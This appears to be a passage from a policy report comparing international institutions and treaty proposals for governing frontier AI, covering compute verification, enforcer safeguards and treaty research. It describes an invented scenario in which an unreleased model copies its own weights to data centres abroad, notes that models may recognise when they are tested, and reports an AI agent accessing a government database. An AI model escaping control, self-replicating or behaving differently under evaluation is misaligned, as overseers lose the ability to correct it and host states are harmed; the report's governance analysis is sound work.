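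Supporters of a treaty reply that governments could move faster if they saw the danger differently. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist today and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as concern grows. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want compulsory incident reports to make that harm visible early. On this view, negotiators should have a draft ready before an accident creates demand for one.

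Under MIRI's draft, the two powers would also give up less than they would by joining a UN agency. Each could veto any decision and keep using existing AI, and neither would depend on the other's inspectors. The draft would let Taiwan, which China regards as its territory, accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The objection still holds for now. An incident channel is a much smaller step than a ban on large training runs, and the American government rejected new global structures in the same week that it agreed to the channel. But the objection applies less to steps that other countries could take now, such as setting up safety institutes, chip registers and common tests. These would leave less to do if the two powers changed their minds.

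### Is verification ready?

A treaty would favour those who cheat if nobody could check compliance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies for tracking compute need significant research before anyone can use them. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing such as satellite images, inspections, and monitoring built into the chips. The more feasible methods help to find chips but reveal much less about what the chips are computing.

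Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough either. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors located 99% of them, they would miss 10,000. At the speed assumed in the earlier example of an IAEA for AI, those 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about three days. A run a thousand times larger would take them almost eight years, so a low limit leaves a useful margin for error, at least at first.

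Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can do much of the checking in person. They would have continuous access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until it had a destruction certificate. This would be expensive and intrusive, but it would require little new technology.

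MIRI's draft, the stricter treaty, is in one respect easier to verify, because inspectors mainly have to establish that no large training run is taking place. Under the conditional treaty, they have to measure the run and then decide whether the model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and judging safety is even harder when models recognise that they are being tested. MIRI's ban on research is the exception, because inspectors could easily miss a new idea written in a notebook.

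Verification could therefore begin now, though it could not guarantee that nobody is cheating. Governments could register new chips and inspect the largest data centres while researchers work on the remaining methods. Secret sites would remain the greatest worry, as they were for the IAEA in Iraq, so a treaty would also rely on spies and whistleblowers.

### Who would restrain the enforcer?

People might reasonably fear a body that could stop AI development anywhere. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide how much computing power everyone else could use without supervision. They could tighten the rules for rivals and grant each other exemptions. Officials would also keep track of thousands of researchers, and an authoritarian government might use the same information to silence critics. Under the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, only a joint laboratory could run the most capable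 AI, so anyone who took control of the laboratory would gain a great advantage over every government.

Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect that perhaps one to ten people would control the system, with little public oversight. A ban would prevent anyone from gaining that power. This reply is persuasive for readers who think superintelligence is coming soon. Those who doubt it would see new surveillance to guard against something that may never exist. The argument also supports a ban more than a joint laboratory, because under a ban there would be no superintelligence for anyone to seize.

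Several designs include useful safeguards. Bayer proposes publishing decisions and audit results, rotating seats and letting those affected appeal. Bayer would also let states veto basic standards but not interfere with technical enforcement. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft also bars inspectors from taking data out of a training site. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would send disputes to a separate adjudicator.

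Proposals with and without a veto both carry risks. MIRI's mutual veto stops the United States and China from using the treaty against each other, but it also lets either block a response to its own violation. Bess would remove the UN veto so that the UN could act, relying on new checks and balances to stop a majority from abusing its power. If those checks failed, a stronger UN would be more dangerous than a weaker one.

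The safest enforcer would probably have only a few strong powers. It could count chips, enter data centres and order a training run to stop, but it would own no frontier AI and command no troops. An independent court could hear appeals while the run was paused, so that a developer could challenge the order without using the delay to finish training.

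## The cases compared: enforcement, legitimacy and speed

No such enforcer exists. If an AI system escaped now, governments would have to respond through existing institutions, under the rules in force in December 2026.

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to rented machines in data centres in Germany, Japan, Kenya and China. The copies have done no damage so far, and nobody knows what they will do next. Germany belongs to all four institutions in Bess's ranking, the United States to all except the EU, Japan to the OECD and the UN, and China and Kenya only to the UN.

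The event is invented, but AI agents have already entered other governments' systems. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The first hours

The people best placed to stop the copies work outside the four institutions. A data centre's owner can switch off the machines, and the host government can usually order the owner to do so under national law. But owners and governments need to know that there is something to look for, and probably only the developer can reliably recognise its model. The most urgent task is therefore to warn them, but no treaty on AI obliges the United States to warn the other four countries.

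In September, Sam Altman asked the Security Council for fast systems for reporting AI incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The incident channel between the United States and China would be one such link, but on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the two countries planned to establish (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). To learn of an incident, Kenya would probably have to rely on informal contacts between engineers, or on the news.

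Germany has a better chance because EU cybersecurity law requires data-centre operators to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and member states' incident response teams share information. But the operator has to notice the incident first, and a model running on rented machines may look like any other customer's software.

On paper, the Security Council has the strongest powers in the first hours. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later. It could act even if there were no attacker to blame, as it did in 2014 when it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to peace. The Council could order all 193 UN members to find the copies and shut them down, if enough of its members voted for the order and no permanent member vetoed it. An order limited to the copies might pass,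 because the American and Chinese governments would each want the other to obey it. Either would probably veto an order that let inspectors into its own data centres.

NATO's council could also meet on the first day if Germany or the United States asked for consultations, as it did in September 2025 after Russian drones entered Poland. It could offer Germany technical help, but any ally could block a joint decision, and NATO has no authority in Japan, Kenya or China. The European Commission could demand documents from the developer. The OECD could do little more than record the first press reports in its incident monitor.

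### The first week

The EU's code of practice gives a developer five days to report that a model has copied out its own weights. If a single copy doubled every 12 hours, there would be four copies after one day and 1,024 after five. A real model would run into limits, such as a shortage of suitable machines, but a one-day deadline could still be much safer than a five-day one.

The Commission might not be able to do much with that report, because the AI Act may not cover a model that was never on sale in Europe and escaped during a test. If the Commission did order the developer to reduce the risk, no member government could veto the order, though the developer could ask the Court of Justice to suspend it. The German authorities would still have to get the machines switched off.

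NATO could send specialists to Germany and pool intelligence about where the copies had gone. Its mutual defence pledge would probably not apply unless the copies did as much damage as an armed attack. The OECD could call a meeting of its members' AI officials, but they would have no emergency powers.

China could announce that it had deleted its copy, but nobody could check. It would also have a strong reason to keep the copy, which would give it a rival's most advanced model without having to steal it. Germany and Japan would face the same temptation, though they would risk more by deceiving an ally. If other countries had a 5% chance of discovering a hidden copy and could impose a penalty of 15, the expected penalty would be only 0.75. Most of the proposed treaties concentrate on training runs, which a country with a finished model doesn't need.

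### The first year

In a year, governments would have time to make new rules. The OECD could add questions to its reporting system and remove the company from its public list, but a single member could delay a new recommendation. NATO could write standards for containing military AI if every ally agreed.

The Security Council could require every state to make its developers contain their models, much as it required controls on weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could create a new agency, but it couldn't make the United States or China admit the agency's inspectors.

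The EU could fine the developer if the AI Act applied, though probably not within the year. It could also amend the Act to close the gap in its rules on testing.

None of the four could confirm that every copy was gone. None could make the United States halt the company's other projects, because only the UN Security Council has the legal power to order that, and the United States has a veto there. If a copy damaged Kenya's power grid, Kenya could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice unless the American government accepted the court's authority over the case.

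### How the real cases compare

The real cases have similar gaps. The table includes the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a comparison from outside the four institutions.

| Case | Whom it binds | Means of checking | Penalty | Time from trigger to action | Powers it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reviews on bribery | 46 countries | Visits by officials from other countries | Published criticism | Over three years from Britain's dropped case to its new law | Fining a country or reopening a case |
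| OECD reporting on AI | Companies that volunteer | Companies' own answers | Removal from a list | 21 months from the G7's launch to the reporting system | Verifying answers |
| Global minimum tax | Large companies, through national laws | Tax returns and reviews of each country's law | Other countries collect the missing tax | Just over two years from agreement to the first taxes | Collecting from exempt American groups when a host country doesn't |
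| Security Council and nuclear inspectors | Nearly every state, though the five permanent members can veto penalties | Inspections, cameras and accounts of material | Sanctions or force | 10 months from referral to sanctions for Iran, 13 years for North Korea | Punishing a permanent member |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Nobody | Published evidence | None | 21 months from the members' promise to the first report | Obtaining companies' data |
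| NATO's mutual defence | 32 allies, each choosing its own response | Shared intelligence | Retaliation against outsiders | One day to the promise, four weeks to the first air patrols | Fining or expelling an ally |
| EU law | 27 governments | Complaints, courts and the Commission | Fines and frozen funds | One week to a court order on Polish logging, over eight years to a fine over Hungarian asylum rules | Removing a government |
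| EU AI Act | Developers that sell in the EU | Documents and tests of models | Fines, restrictions and recalls | Five weeks from OpenAI's tracing of the Hugging Face break-in to the first formal requests | Supervising purely military AI |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | States that join | Inspectors at chip sites, intelligence and interviews | Sanctions, then disruption | Immediate limits in an emergency, but no state has signed | Acting against the United States or China without its consent |
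| Montreal Protocol | Every country | National reports, trade licences and measurements of the air | Trade restrictions | 16 months from signing to taking effect | Inspecting factories by surprise |

Bodies acted fastest when they already had a procedure and did not need new consent. NATO members only had to apply a promise they had made in 1949, and the EU's court already had the power to issue emergency orders. Bodies were slowest when a member with a veto was unwilling to act, or when governments had to write the rules first.

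### Broad membership or strong obligations

Agreements with more members tend to impose weaker obligations. The UN's dialogue on AI drew 170 countries, which made no commitments, while the EU's 27 members accept fines and court orders. When a group decides by consensus, each new member can insist on weaker terms. Small groups can have weak rules too. Only nine states had signed the Paris Call by the day after its launch, and it has no penalties.

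The Security Council, the global minimum tax and the Montreal Protocol all combine broad membership with real penalties. The first two do so partly by making exceptions for powerful countries. Five countries can veto any Security Council action against themselves, and American companies are exempt from the minimum tax rules that the United States objected to.

The Montreal Protocol instead made its main allowances for developing countries, which got about ten extra years to phase out the chemicals and help from a fund that richer members paid into. A similar allowance in an AI treaty would reduce safety only slightly, because most poor countries have no frontier AI to restrict. Exempting the United States or China would reduce it more.

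### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 the international lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to combine the statistical research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects among 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The studies covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

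*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only the treaties on trade and finance had measurable success overall. In the other five fields, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference.

This counts against the OECD's reporting system and the Paris Call, which rely mainly on transparency. It also fits the compliance condition, because without a penalty, a party that cheats loses nothing even if it is certain to be caught.

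Hoffman and colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties to win diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. AI developers could use voluntary pledges in the same way. But the finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly every country has joined the convention, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

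The main finding has limits too. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the penalties may not be why those treaties work. The 224 studies cover a tiny share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman call for better and broader research. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as those that provided for American and Soviet missile inspections.

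To compare different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both give a z-statistic of 2, so the method is better at showing whether treaties had an effect than how large it was.

Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Larger negotiating groups also seemed to produce weaker treaties, which supports the trade-off between breadth and strength. However, economic bodies mostly negotiate about trade and finance, so their success may be due more to the subject than to the forum.

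Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effect when they measured from the date it took legal force. Hoffman concludes that effective treaties work largely by changing what governments regard as normal. If so, softer agreements may help, and negotiating an AI treaty could do some good before it becomes law. But it would take a strong change in norms to make a government give up the lead in AI.

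### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol shows that a UN treaty can succeed. After talks under the UN Environment Programme, 24 countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, over about 12 years. Members have since tightened the schedule repeatedly and extended the treaty to nearly 100 chemicals. Every country has joined, and the ozone layer should recover by about 2066.

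To put pressure on countries outside the Montreal Protocol, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from those countries starting in 1990, as UNEP's *Article 4* shows. The original text also provided for bans on products containing CFCs, so a country outside the treaty risked losing export markets for its refrigerators as well as its chemicals.

These bans became more powerful as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out and exports 30 worth of the affected goods. If members buy a fifth of those exports, the bans cost it 6, so it does better to stay out. If members buy half, the bans cost it 15, so it does better to join. Once it joins, the bans cost the remaining outsiders more.

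Nobody can say exactly how much the bans contributed, because CFCs had cheap substitutes, the fund paid poorer countries' costs, and American producers came to support the treaty. The penalties probably worked because they only had to persuade governments that could already comply fairly cheaply.

The treaty also had an unusual advantage in catching cheats. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes the licences members need to import and export the chemicals, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply once the findings were public. An escaped or secretly trained AI model couldn't be detected this way. The ozone layer could also withstand several years of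 cheating, but people might not be able to withstand that much cheating on AI rules.

### What the public thinks of the UN, NATO and the EU

Surveys suggest that the UN, NATO and the EU each have more supporters than opponents. In spring 2026, a median of 55% of people across 37 countries viewed the UN favourably and 37% viewed it unfavourably, according to the Pew Research Center's *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (2026). Pew's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* (2026) reports a higher median for NATO, 65% favourable across 13 of its members. The EU's median was 62% across eight European countries, up from 49% in 2016, according to Puresource News's summary of another Pew survey.

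Pew asked about NATO only in member countries, so these figures don't show that NATO is more popular than the UN. In a single group of Americans surveyed in April for YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026), 51% viewed the UN favourably, 50% NATO and 46% the EU. But in Poland, which borders Russia, 78% view NATO favourably, compared with 60% for the UN. Fear of a common danger may improve an institution's standing more than its procedures do.

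Among the countries in the invented event, 72% of people in Kenya view the UN favourably, as do 66% in Germany, 54% in the United States and 36% in Japan. Pew surveyed 37 countries, but China was not one of them. In the United States, 76% of liberals view the UN favourably but only 35% of conservatives do, so an agency that relied on American cooperation could lose it after an election.

The UN has also become less popular in some countries that had usually supported it. The share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 80% to 63% in Nigeria within a year, and from 83% to 67% in the Philippines over two years. Favourable views rose in only one country, Sri Lanka.

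People can also view an institution favourably without seeing its authority as legitimate. Someone may like the UN's work with refugees and still object if it orders a local data centre to close. Pollsters could ask people directly whether an international body should be able to stop a dangerous AI project in their country. Until they do, these surveys show only that the UN, NATO and the EU would start with some goodwill.

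### One institution or several

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single body could do everything AI governance requires, and that a "regime complex" will probably emerge. This is a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and groups of cities.

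This arrangement lets governments choose a different group for each job. All countries can discuss the science, while a few allies share security secrets. Governments can also start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. By late 2026, something like this arrangement was forming, with groups of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's panel and dialogue.

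Turobov and colleagues provide some evidence that four such bodies' approaches to AI mostly complemented one another. They analysed 714 policy documents on AI published between 2016 and March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, then reviewed the results by hand.

That is encouraging for shared standards, but less so for emergencies, because four organisations can agree on every principle and still all leave the same job undone. In the invented event, for example, none of them is responsible for warning Kenya. The collection also leaves out the EU's documents and ends before the break-ins of 2026, and it shows what organisations wrote, which may differ from what they would do.

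The Carnegie Endowment recognises that overlapping institutions, without a body to coordinate them, can duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them, or set up a rival one. A single agency would make it clearer whom to contact, but its powers would depend on what the United States and China would accept, and if it failed, no other institution would be in place to take over.

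In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that any existing institution is well suited to a global AI crisis. They argue that most cannot constrain the leading AI powers and lack the necessary speed and technical skill. They wrote in March, before the EU gained its enforcement powers and the Security Council met on loss of control. Both developments help, but the invented event suggests the doubts are still justified.

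They expect lasting rules to come only after a crisis. Even then, according to Chatham House, governments mostly speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones. It therefore makes sense to agree on an emergency procedure beforehand, and Chatham House suggests the UN's office for digital technology could develop one for cross-border AI incidents.

The response to the Chernobyl disaster is a good precedent for quick international agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They could act this quickly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The United States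 and the Soviet Union signed on the first day.

An equivalent for AI could work alongside other institutions. Each country would name a contact available day and night, and all would use a common definition of an AI incident, which Yoshua Bengio asked for at the Security Council in September. The country where a model was built would also have to pass on whatever the developer knew about recognising it. The American and Chinese governments might accept this more easily than inspections, because each would receive warnings as well as give them.

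The duty would be useful only if developers told their own governments promptly. States would also want exceptions for secret projects, as they did in 1986, when they made notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. A warning would help Kenya find its copy but would not stop another country from keeping one.
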